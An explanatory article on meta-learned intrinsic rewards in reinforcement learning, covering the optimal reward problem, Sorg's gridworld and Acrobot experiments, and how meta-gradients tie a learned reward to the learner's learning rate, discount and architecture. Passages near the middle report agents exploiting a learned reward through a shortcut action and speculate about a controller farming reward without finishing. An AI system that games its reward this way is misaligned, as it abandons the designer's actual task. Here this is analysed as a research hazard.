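# How meta-learned intrinsic rewards depend on the learner they were trained with

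## What a learned reward is optimised for

A meta-learned intrinsic reward is a training signal for a reinforcement learning agent, produced by a second optimisation process instead of being written by hand as usual. The second process trains a learner on a candidate reward, measures how well that learner then does at the designer's task, and changes the reward to raise that score. Because the process tests the reward only on that one learner, the finished reward may suit the learner's architecture and settings as well as the task, and it may be less useful for training a different learner.

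### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets a number, the reward. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the reward summed over time, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Tasks often come in episodes, which are separate attempts with a beginning and an end. A *lifetime* is one complete training run, from the agent's initialisation to its last update, and can include hundreds of episodes.

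Q-learning is one of the oldest ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. When action a takes it from s to a new state s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here α is the *learning rate*, which sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε, the *exploration rate*, it takes a random one.

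*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the policy's parameters to make actions that were followed by high return more likely. *Actor-critic* methods add a critic, which estimates the expected return from each state (a *value function*). They compare outcomes with this estimate when updating the policy, called the actor. A2C and PPO are two common actor-critic algorithms.

### One reward to judge by, another to learn from

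These algorithms don't depend on where r comes from. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that the theory requires only that r be bounded. The designer can therefore train the agent on a reward that differs from the quantity the designer cares about.

Ordinarily, a single reward serves two purposes, which *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls evaluation and guidance. Separating these purposes gives two rewards. The *extrinsic reward* defines the task, and the designer judges the agent by it. The *intrinsic reward* is what the agent trains on, and the designer chooses it because it leads to more extrinsic reward in the end. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. Its designer wants wins, but wins are rare and come late, so it may help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen,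 even though the designer doesn't value the capture itself.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the psychological term "intrinsic" to a 1950 paper on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being rewarded. It concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree, since some rewarded events lead to success directly and others indirectly. An intrinsic reward in the sense used here can therefore be given for anything, including success at the task itself, although in machine learning the term often brings to mind curiosity bonuses. Designs differ in whether the agent sees the extrinsic reward during training. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) adds the learned reward to the extrinsic one, while *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng,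 Oh and colleagues, 2019) trains the policy on the learned reward alone.

### The optimal reward problem

If the designer may pick any reward, which is the best? Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the question formally in 2009, with evolution in the designer's place. Sorg's thesis states it for a single designer building a single agent:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle \,\big]$$

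In the formula, M is the environment and G is the agent, which Sorg defines as any mapping from histories to probabilities over actions. G(R) is the agent running on the reward function R. Running G(R) in M produces a history h, the full sequence of observations and actions. Chance affects both the agent and the environment, so h is one sample from a distribution. R_O is the extrinsic reward, which Sorg calls the objective reward, and U combines it over the history, for example as a discounted sum or an average per step. The expectation 𝔼 averages the result over the possible histories. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is prepared to search, and R* is the one with the highest average.

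Apart from the search itself, R appears on the right-hand side only inside G(R), so a candidate reward's score depends entirely on what this agent does with it. The formula has no term for whether the reward describes the task sensibly or whether another agent could use it.

Sorg considers a single environment, while Singh, Lewis and Barto consider a distribution of environments. This makes no difference, because a distribution can be treated as one environment in which a random draw at the start determines which of them the agent is in.

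Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) write a learning agent's policy parameters at step t as θ_t = f(θ_{t−1}, η), where η denotes the parameters of the intrinsic reward and f is the update rule. They draw the initial parameters θ₀ from a distribution of random policies, draw a task, and run the updates for a whole lifetime. They seek the η that maximises lifetime extrinsic return, averaged over these draws. The *inner learner* is the part involving f and θ, namely the network's architecture, its initialisation, the algorithm and the learning rate. The *outer loop* is the optimisation that changes η. Changing the learning rate changes f, and therefore the function that the outer loop maximises.

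Bratman and colleagues conclude that the set of optimal rewards depends jointly on the agent, the environment and the objective reward. They call this the formal departure from other work on reward design. The contrast is sharpest with potential-based reward shaping, a method Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 for adding hints to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. For a given environment and task, that guarantee holds for any agent, whereas a meta-learned reward has no guarantee that is independent of the learner. The shaping guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns, however, and Sorg found agents and environments for which the best shaping reward falls short of the best reward overall.

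Dependence on the agent is thus part of what "optimal reward" means, and finding some of it should surprise nobody. In one of Sorg's small simulated worlds, raising a Q-learner's exploration rate was enough to change which food the best reward steered it towards. The definition leaves the size of the effect open, though. A function of three things can be nearly flat in one of them, and two quite different learners might share an optimal reward. Write V_G(R) for the expected extrinsic return of agent G when it trains on R. If a new learner G′ uses the reward that is best for G in place of the one that is best for itself, it loses

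$$V_{G'}(R^*_{G'}) - V_{G'}(R^*_{G})$$

which is the *coupling gap*. As long as both rewards come from the same search set and the optimisation is exact, the gap cannot be negative. Whether it is large enough to worry about is an empirical matter.

### From exhaustive search to gradients

The first methods tried every candidate reward in a set. Singh, Lewis and Barto ran Q-learning agents in a small gridworld on 3,240 candidates in one experiment and 54,000 in another. They scored each candidate at its best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid, so the winner suits a small family of Q-learners rather than one fixed agent. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced enumeration with a gradient for agents that plan ahead. The planner turns rewards into behaviour by a known calculation, so the reward's parameters act as parameters of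 the policy, and their gradient can be computed. Zheng, Oh and Singh extended this to policy-gradient learners in 2018 by differentiating through the learner's own updates, which gives the *meta-gradient*. Their method worked within one lifetime on one task; the 2019 paper extended it to many lifetimes, each starting from a fresh random policy. Researchers still use searches based only on scores, without gradients. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched over a reward with twelve parameters using an evolutionary method (CMA-ES) and random sampling, which took 1,560 training runs with a single configuration of PPO.

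### Two guarantees

In the optimal reward problem, if the search set includes the extrinsic reward R_O, the optimal reward R* does at least as well as R_O by the designer's own measure, because R* has the highest score in that set. Sorg notes that this holds even when the agent and the designer add up reward differently, for instance when the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not.

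In practice the outer loop estimates each reward's score from a limited number of noisy training runs, so the reward with the highest estimate may not be the best one. When Metoyer retrained the three best CMA-ES candidates on fresh random seeds, all three scored lower than they had in the search, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks like the usual effect of selecting the highest of several noisy scores, but that may not fully explain it. The random-search finalists all scored higher on their fresh seeds, and Metoyer offers the change of seeds as a competing explanation. The reward finally selected from the CMA-ES run still beat training on the task reward alone on all three tasks in the final evaluation, so the search had found a real improvement. But the assurance applies to true averages, so a learned reward has to be tested again on runs that weren't used to choose it.

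A second restriction, more important for reuse, is that the proof compares two scores of the *same* agent. It puts no lower limit on a different agent's score with R*, which could be lower than with the extrinsic reward alone.

The other guarantee is that an agent without limits gains nothing from an optimal reward. If an agent given the extrinsic reward already behaves as well as any agent could in that environment, its expected extrinsic return is at the maximum and no other reward can raise it. Sorg compares a limited agent with an unlimited one, running each once with the extrinsic reward and once with the best reward for that agent. The unlimited agent performs equally well with both. With its optimal reward, the limited agent performs somewhere between its own level with the extrinsic reward and the unlimited agent's level. On this account, reward design is a way to make up for an agent's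 limits, a claim that goes back to *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010).

No practical learner is "without limits". The condition covers learning as well as planning and memory, because an agent that wastes experience, or whose lifetime is too short for it to converge, falls short of the best achievable behaviour. The tendency still carries over to real cases. Sorg observes that reward design has less room to help as the range of agents a designer can build widens. A strong new learner may therefore gain little from a reward learned with a different agent simply because it would have gained little from any reward.

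### Useful to some learners, or fitted to one

Almost every reward helps some learners more than others, including rewards that were never optimised by an outer loop. This is easy to confuse with the separate claim that a reward optimised through one learner is fitted to that learner, so that it works better for that learner, and worse for others, than a reward optimised through a different learner would.

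Hand-written intrinsic rewards can depend on the learner without having been fitted to it. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) compares several of them in a setting where an agent chooses which of several signals to learn to predict. Some signals are mostly noise, and one drifts slowly and is worth attending to. With predictors that do not adjust their own learning rate, two of the rewards, one based on surprise and one on how much the predictor's weights change, drew the agent towards the noise. A small step size in the predictor reduced the reward for noisy signals and greatly increased it for the drifting one. These rewards depend heavily on the learner because they are computed from what the learner is doing.

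Testing whether a learned reward is fitted to one learner requires giving it to a second learner and comparing it with a reward learned through that second learner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learner A scores 10 when trained on the extrinsic reward alone and 30 with a reward learned through A, while learner B scores 28 alone and 32 with A's reward. The gain falls from 20 for A to 4 for B, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the reward is fitted to A. If a reward learned through B also brings B to 32, B just had less to gain. If B's own reward brings it to 45, B scores 13 lower with A's reward than with its own, and fitting could explain that gap.

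Even then, fitting is only one possible explanation. Real searches are approximate, so B's reward might just be better, perhaps because the search through B went more smoothly. Training A on B's reward would help tell these explanations apart. If A now earns 40, A's original reward was a poor solution for both learners. If A drops to 20, each learner does best on the reward that came from it, which fitting would explain but a general difference in quality between the two rewards would not.

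Comparing rewards from different learners also requires knowing how much two rewards differ when they come from the same learner. Metoyer's study selected two rewards, one from each search method, using the same PPO configuration for both. On the tasks used in the search, the registered tests found no advantage for the CMA-ES reward over the other. On a task that neither search had seen, the two rewards' average success over training was 0.457 and 0.298, a gap of 0.159 with no change of learner. If one of the rewards had come from a different learner, a reader could easily have attributed the gap to the learner, so a single reward from each of two learners cannot show that the learner caused a difference. Showing that requires several independent runs of the outer loop per learner, and a crossing that is clearly larger than the spread among those runs.

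## Which limits of the agent a reward makes up for

It is hard to explain why an outer loop produces a particular reward for a large neural network. It is easier with a very simple agent whose faults are known in advance. In 2010 Sorg and colleagues built a series of such agents. For each one they chose a limit, wrote down a few reward features that might make up for it, and used a search to set the weights. A large weight on something the designer doesn't value suggests that the reward is making up for something the agent can't do for itself.

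### Planning too few steps ahead

The first experiment uses a 3×3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The extrinsic reward is 1 per worm, and the return is the average reward per step. The agent sees the whole grid, including the worm. It learns a model of its moves by counting what followed each action, plans *d* steps ahead with that model, and takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties at random.

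From the worst position, the agent has to look 8 steps ahead to find any reward. With a smaller *d*, no plan reaches the worm from some positions. Every action there has a value of zero, so the agent moves at random until it happens to get close enough.

To the reward for eating, Sorg and colleagues added a recency feature:

$$\phi_c(s,a,h) = 1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}$$

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s, given its history h. The score is 0 if the agent last did so one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago, and 0.9 if it was ten. A positive weight on this score rewards the agent for doing what it hasn't done recently, which makes its exploration systematic. The bonus never disappears permanently, which suits a world where the food keeps moving.

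A separate search found the best weights for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can influence it and the gain from an intrinsic reward is zero. The gain is also zero from depth 8 up, because the agent already behaves optimally with the extrinsic reward. In between, the gain is large. At some depths, the agent with its best intrinsic reward did at least as well as an agent that planned two steps further with only the extrinsic reward.

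The benefit therefore peaks at a middling level of ability, because an agent must be able to act on the reward but still limited enough to need it. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit. A new learner can fail to benefit because it is too weak or too strong.

### Not seeing the food

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the agent now sees the worm only when standing on it. The agent's planning depth is not limited, but it treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it has no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. For comparison, Sorg and colleagues also built an agent without this fault. It plans with a *belief state*, which is a probability for each place where the worm might be.

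| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, extrinsic reward | 0.0000086 |
| Limited agent, best intrinsic reward | 0.0745 |
| Belief-state agent | 0.1153 |

With the extrinsic reward, the limited agent ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, about 700 times worse than acting at random. Sorg's thesis explains that the agent tends to get stuck exploring the same location. With the best intrinsic reward, the same agent ate a worm about every 13 steps, roughly 65% of the belief-state agent's rate, so the reward makes up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

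That reward has a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change what these agents do, so the search considered only weight vectors of length 1, and the informative part is the ratio, nearly 7 to 1 in favour of recency. The designer only wants worms, so this ratio would be absurd as a description of the designer's goal. Sorg explains that the recency term has to make the agent explore and also outweigh the model's repeated false predictions of nearby food, which the agent's own history contradicts. The recency weight therefore partly reflects how wrong the model is, and an agent with a better model would presumably need a smaller weight.

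### Wrong models and coarse value estimates

In the third and fourth experiments, the agent has unlimited planning depth but a model with a wrong assumption. The third, Dark Room, has a room in the middle of the map covering two squares, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both. In the model, the agent's next location depends only on its observed location and its action, which is false inside the room. With the extrinsic reward, the agent goes in, comes out on the side it entered from, and tries again, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the fourth, Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm. The result of a move near the fan therefore depends on where the worm is, but the model predicts moves without using the worm's location. The agent keeps trying to push past the fan when walking around would be faster.

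To deal with this, Sorg and colleagues used a feature that tracks the model's recent prediction errors for each transition. In both worlds the search gave it a large negative weight (−0.963 in Dark Room), so the agent avoids places it can't predict. But every model is inaccurate at first, and an agent that only avoided errors might never collect enough data to improve its model. A second feature therefore adds a small reward for actions the agent has rarely tried, and this reward fades as the agent gains experience.

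They also swapped the two rewards between the worlds, and tried a third reward made by rounding off the weights. The figures are worms per step:

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward alone | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best behaviour that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

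In Windy World, the Dark Room reward produced about 95% of the gain that Windy World's own reward did. This fits the idea that the reward compensates for a fault in the agent more than for a feature of the map. The test favored transfer, though, because each map has one trap of the same general kind, a place that the model can't represent. The agent was also the same throughout, so the result is evidence that the reward transfers to new environments, not to new learners.

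The fifth experiment uses a standard task called Acrobot, a two-link arm that hangs from a pivot and has a motor only at its middle joint. The agent has to swing the tip above a line, and the designer wants it to finish 50 episodes in as few steps as possible. The agent is a Q-learner that can't store a separate value for every position and speed of the arm, so it cuts each dimension into *k* bins and shares estimates within them. Adding the tip's height *h* as a reward feature helped at every resolution tested except *k* = 2, where the value estimates were too coarse to use it.

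The best reward found was roughly −0.1 + *h* at all resolutions, so exchanging rewards between learners with quite different resolutions should reduce performance very little. This is evidence against strong coupling between reward and learner, at least within this family of learners. But with only two weights the rewards had little room to differ, so the result may not carry over to a reward with thousands of parameters.

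### Fish or bait

Sorg's thesis adds an experiment in which the main limit is time. One corner of a 6×6 grid has an endless supply of worms, and another has an endless supply of fish. The extrinsic reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. To eat worms, the agent only has to find their corner and stay there. For each fish, it has to pick up a new worm and carry it around some barriers to the fish corner, without eating it, before it can eat there.

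The agent is a Q-learner with a table of values that all start at zero, a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate ε of 0.1. The intrinsic reward consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for every other step. Sorg searched for the best three numbers separately for each *horizon*, the number of steps before the agent can no longer earn anything. The horizons ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

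The baseline was the extrinsic reward plus whichever constant worked best at that horizon. Adding a constant preserves the designer's preferences but changes how a Q-learner explores. In Singh and colleagues' search, the best reward that distinguished only between fed and hungry states gave hungry states a slightly negative reward. This made the agent's initial estimates near zero too optimistic, so it explored efficiently. The negative reward had the same effect as raising the learner's starting values, so a learner that already starts with optimistic estimates would benefit less from it.

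The best intrinsic reward beat this baseline at every horizon. At horizons up to 25,000 steps the lead was small, and nearly all the extrinsic return came from eating worms. From 26,000 steps on, nearly all of it came from fish. Fishing needs a long horizon because this learner takes about 12,000 steps to learn it and then needs time to make up the return it missed. With the baseline reward, the agent didn't switch to fishing until a horizon of about 40,000, and from there on the best intrinsic reward led by about 450.

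The weights show the same change. For horizons below 12,000, the reward is slightly positive for eating worms and zero for eating fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000, the learner could discover fishing but wouldn't have time to benefit from it, so the reward is strongly positive for worms and strongly negative for fish, even though the designer values fish 25 times as much as worms. From 26,000, the reward is positive for fish and negative for worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait.

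The horizon at which the best reward switches from worms to fish also depends on the exploration rate, ε. It got longer as Sorg raised ε. A random action can make the agent eat the worm it is carrying. There are six actions, so if the random choice is uniform, a worm survives a ten-step trip about 85% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 42% of the time at ε = 0.5. A higher ε therefore makes fishing harder to learn, and the agent needs a longer life to benefit from it. As a result, at some horizons the best rewards for two values of ε are opposite.

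The size of that change doesn't measure the size of the coupling. At the switch point, the reward that favours worms and the reward that favours fish earn about the same, because that is where one overtakes the other. Two rewards can therefore have opposite signs and a coupling gap near zero. The gap grows as the learner moves away from the switch point, but Sorg's plot of the switch against ε doesn't show how fast.

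A reward doesn't always show which of the learner's limits it makes up for. If a reward penalises fish, one could guess that something kept the learner from fishing profitably, but not whether it was a short life, a high exploration rate or slow learning.

### If the limit goes and the reward stays

Suppose a stronger agent uses a reward fitted to a weak one. Nothing in the search ensured that the reward ranks behaviours correctly if the weak agent couldn't carry them out. The stronger agent can carry them out, and it will follow the reward's ranking even where the designer would disagree. The better it is at maximising reward, the worse this problem becomes. A reward that helped the weak agent could therefore make the stronger one do worse than it would with the extrinsic reward alone.

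In the first experiment, planners with a depth of 8 or more are already optimal with the extrinsic reward, so a reward designed for another planner can't improve their performance and may reduce it. Sorg and colleagues didn't give a shallow planner's reward to a deep one, so the size of any loss is unknown.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Fish-or-Bait experiment, if a short life counts as a limit of the agent. The Q-learner has no information about its horizon, so its behavior up to a given step doesn't depend on when its life ends. Sorg plots learning curves for the reward fitted to 25,000 steps and the one fitted to 26,000. With the first, the agent earns 0.04 per step. With the second, it spends 12,000 steps learning to fish but still has the higher total by step 26,000, so it must earn roughly 0.07 per step once it can fish. At these rates, the agent would earn about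 2,000 by step 50,000 with the first reward and 2,800 with the second. The baseline is about 450 behind the best reward at that horizon, so it would end near 2,400. These totals are rough estimates from the rates, not figures that Sorg reports. If they are about right, the reward fitted to the shorter life starts out slightly better than the baseline and ends up clearly worse.

A faster learner should have the same problem, though there is no curve to confirm this. If it could fish almost from the start, it would earn about 1,800 in 25,000 steps with the extrinsic reward, but at most 1,000 with the reward that penalises fish, because it would stick to worms.

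The Acrobot reward may have a trap of its own. An episode ends when the tip reaches *h* = 0.5, but the reward, −0.1 + *h*, is already positive above *h* = 0.1, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. A controller skilled enough to keep the tip mostly between those heights could collect reward indefinitely by never finishing. This concern comes only from reading the formula. The motor may be too weak to keep the tip there, and the Q-learners in the experiment finished sooner with this reward than without it.

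A recent study by Metoyer shows a gain turning into a loss, though for a different reason. Metoyer used a search to find a reward that tracks four "needs" and rewards the agent when an event, such as picking up an object, reduces one of them. Metoyer then retrained agents on it in a key-and-door task with one extra action, which set all the needs to zero and immediately gave the agent the reward for doing so. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on the task reward alone. Yet the agents' intrinsic reward per episode rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637, close to the maximum of 0.640. The action didn't exist during the search, so the search couldn't select against rewards that agents could exploit with it. A stronger learner might likewise discover a behaviour that the original learner never found, but Metoyer changed the environment and kept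 the same learner, so the result supports this only by analogy. The comparison with task-only training also used different random seeds and was not a registered test.

Some fitted rewards look much safer to give to a stronger learner. The Fish-or-Bait reward for long horizons ranks fish first, as the designer's reward does, so such a learner should fish under either reward. A weaker learner is at risk with the fitted reward, since it would pass up worms for fish that it never learns to catch.

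The main penalty in the Dark Room reward depends on the agent's own prediction errors. For an agent with a correct model, those errors average out to about zero, so the penalty should mostly vanish. A penalty for being in the room's location could have produced the same detour in the limited agent. But it would also have kept a better agent out of the room, and Sorg thinks an unlimited agent would probably go through it. The recency weight of 0.989 stays the same however good the agent is, so an agent that can remember where it has looked would still get most of its reward for doing whatever it hasn't done lately.

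Sorg describes a range of rewards that helps explain these cases. A reward at one end is 0 when the agent takes the action a given policy would take, and −1 otherwise. Any agent that plans at least one step ahead will follow that policy, whatever its model of the world. Such a reward would transfer perfectly between planners, in that they would all behave identically, but none of them could do better than the policy written into it. A reward at the other end is given for reaching a goal and leaves the route to the agent. Sorg argues that the less limited an agent is, the better it does with rewards near the goal end. He offers this as an intuitive argument, and none of the experiments above tests it by moving a reward from a weaker agent to a stronger one.

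## How training through one learner makes the reward depend on its settings

In Sorg's searches, the agent's settings affected the choice of reward only through each candidate's score. With a meta-gradient, the settings appear as terms in the formula that updates the reward, so we can see where each one enters.

### One policy update, differentiated

The simplest case is LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018. The agent has a policy π with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. After an episode it adds up, for each step t, the discounted rewards that followed, with a weight of λ on the learned ones:

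$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\big[\,r^{ex}_i + \lambda\, r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\,\big]$$

It then moves the policy's parameters:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right points towards making the chosen action more likely, and a negative G_t reverses the step.

Next, the outer loop works out how a small change in η would have changed the extrinsic return J of the new policy. Since η affects that return only through θ′, the chain rule gives two factors:

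$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The first is the ordinary policy gradient of extrinsic return, taken at the new policy. LIRPG estimates it from the episode it already has, reweighted by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which saves running a second episode. The other factor comes from differentiating the policy update. The extrinsic rewards don't depend on η, so they drop out, and multiplying the factors gives

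$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex} = \alpha\lambda \sum_t k_t \sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i), \qquad k_t = \nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}(\theta')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here k_t is a single number for each step. It is positive if making the action a_t more likely would raise the new policy's extrinsic return. The outer loop raises the learned rewards that followed a_t when k_t is positive and lowers them when it is negative.

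The learning rate α appears in two places. As a factor in front, it only scales the outer loop's step. It also determines θ′, the point at which the outer loop measures the extrinsic gradient. With a tiny α, θ′ is almost the same as θ, and the direction of the meta-gradient hardly depends on α. With a large α, the outer loop evaluates the reward using the extrinsic gradient at the end of a large step.

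The discount γ determines how much credit an action gets for later events. An event ten steps after the action has a weight of 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99.

The learned reward depends on the policy network's architecture through k_t. In a policy that stores separate parameters for every state, making an action more likely in one state does not change behaviour in the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so the same update also changes behaviour in states that the network treats as similar, and k_t includes the effects of those changes. Two architectures can therefore give k_t different signs for the same action in the same state.

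The outer sum runs over an episode that the current policy produced, so the reward gets no direct training signal for states the policy doesn't visit. The reward network extrapolates the reward's value in those states.

LIRPG looks ahead by one policy update. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, derive the general case and show that LIRPG keeps only part of it. Over several updates, the effect of η on the policy builds up like this:

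$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = (I + \alpha H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta} + \alpha B_k$$

B_k is the direct effect of the reward's parameters on update k, and H_k is how that update changes with small changes in the policy parameters it starts from. LIRPG keeps only αB_k. With more updates, the factors I + αH_k multiply, so higher powers of α appear and the curvature of the policy network matters as well as its slope.

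### Many lifetimes, one kind of learner

LIRPG works within a single run, so each change to the reward suits the policy at that moment. The multi-lifetime method of Zheng and colleagues starts every run, or lifetime, with a newly drawn task and a random policy. The agent updates its policy after each trajectory of 4 to 16 steps, depending on the domain. After five updates, the outer loop adjusts η with a meta-gradient taken through all five, and the lifetime continues from the latest policy. The experiments ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times.

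A recurrent network computes the reward and carries a memory from step to step. Its input is the history of the agent's whole lifetime, including extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes, so the same event can earn different rewards at different points in that lifetime. When Zheng and colleagues replaced this network with one that received only the current step, the agent performed much worse in their four gridworld domains.

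An exact meta-gradient would have to go back through the entire lifetime, which can contain thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues cut it off after N = 5. To account for what happens later, they train a *lifetime value function* V, a second recurrent network that estimates the remaining extrinsic return from the history τ so far:

$$G^{life}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n})$$

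The rewards in this sum are extrinsic, and the discount is 0.99. The intrinsic reward can still get credit for an action that earns nothing now but reveals where the reward is, provided V has learned to predict the benefit.

Between lifetimes, only the task and the policy's initial weights vary. The network architecture, update rule, learning rate, discount and length of life stay the same within each domain. Because the initial weights are random, a reward that worked only from a particular set of them would score badly on average. But the training doesn't penalise a reward for working only at the source learner's learning rate. Varying that rate between lifetimes would add this penalty, and training over many learners is one option for making a reward easier to reuse.

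### Learning rate and the size of the reward

Suppose a policy has two actions and a single parameter, the logit z, which gives the first action probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Either action ends the episode, and the learned reward for the first is higher by Δ. The expected policy gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. At z = 0, both actions have probability 0.5, so with Δ = 16 the gradient is 0.25 × 16 = 4.

A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 moves z by 2, and the probability of the first action rises to 0.88. A learner with a rate of 0.05 moves z by only 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.55. If the task requires the agent to switch to the first action almost immediately, a difference of 16 is about right for the first learner and far too small for the second.

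Under plain gradient ascent, multiplying the reward by 10 restores the effect exactly, since 0.25 × 160 × 0.05 = 2. This works only if the learned reward is the sole influence on the update. The agents in the multi-lifetime experiments also had an entropy bonus, which favours random behaviour and has a fixed coefficient. Scaling up the reward alone makes that bonus relatively weaker, so its coefficient must also be multiplied by 10, as must the extrinsic reward in LIRPG.

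Changing how a policy represents its probabilities can have the same effect as changing the learning rate. Suppose the two-action policy has a separate logit for each action. At a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises one logit by 2 and lowers the other by 2, and the probability jumps to 0.98, even though the starting policy, the reward and the learning rate are the same as before. In a larger network, the corresponding factor is hard to calculate and can differ from state to state, so multiplying by a single number won't correct for it.

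Many learners contain steps that cancel the reward's scale. In actor-critic methods, the *advantage* measures how much better an outcome was than the critic expected. These methods often normalise the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward and the critic's estimates by ten leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, which also cancels a constant factor in the gradients almost exactly.

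With such a learner, the reward's overall scale doesn't matter. The learning rate still does, but rescaling the reward no longer compensates for it. With PPO's usual clipping value of 0.2, the incentive to raise an action's probability also disappears once the probability has grown by 20% since the agent collected the data, however large the reward. For an action that started at 0.5, this happens at 0.6.

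Normalisation also removes the scale of reward differences, which a learned reward may have relied on. Under plain gradient ascent, nearly equal rewards for all actions leave the policy almost unchanged, so the outer loop can control how fast the agent learns by making reward differences larger or smaller. If a new learner divides by the standard deviation of each batch, a batch whose differences are all around 0.01 can move the policy as far as one whose differences are around 16. Noise would then change the policy even where the reward was meant to hold it still. Zheng and colleagues used plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 in three of their four domains, and Adam in the fourth. Their rewards in the first three could have relied on scale, but they didn't examine whether this happened.

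### Discount factor

Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour has the highest return under a learned reward. Suppose the reward gives the agent 0.05 for every step it spends in some region. Leaving takes five steps, with a reward of 0 on each of the first four and 1 on the fifth, which ends the episode. Staying forever has a discounted return of 0.05/(1 − γ), and leaving has a discounted return of γ⁴.

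| Discount γ | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 0.96 |

The preference flips at a discount of about 0.93. If the source learner used 0.8 or 0.9, the small rewards did no lasting harm, and removing them would have done little to improve the outer loop's objective. A new learner with a discount of 0.99 would stay in the region permanently. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't help, since it scales both columns equally.

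The size of this problem depends on episode length. In some of the gridworlds that Zheng and colleagues used, episodes last at most 10 steps. With that limit, staying is worth only 0.48 even at γ = 0.99, so the agent would still leave. Their other domains allow 100 steps, where staying would be worth 3.2.

Their agents applied a discount of 0.9 to the intrinsic reward, whereas 0.99 is a common default, so a new user could easily change the discount by accident. The simplest precaution is to pass on the discount along with the reward, which is possible whenever the new learner's discount can be changed.

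### Rewards that follow a schedule

A reward that depends on the agent's history can also suit how quickly the source learner changes its behaviour. The clearest example is Non-stationary ABC, a 5×5 room with three objects, where reaching any object ends the episode. One of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and their values swap every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. B is always worth −0.5.

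An agent that trains on the extrinsic reward commits to the good object and takes some time to abandon it after a swap. Averaged over 30 random seeds, agents given the learned reward recovered faster than those given the extrinsic reward alone or with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Zheng and colleagues plotted the learned reward around the swap at episode 500 and found that it turned negative a few episodes beforehand, while the agent was still earning 1 per episode. This made the policy more random, so the agent was less committed to the old object when its value changed.

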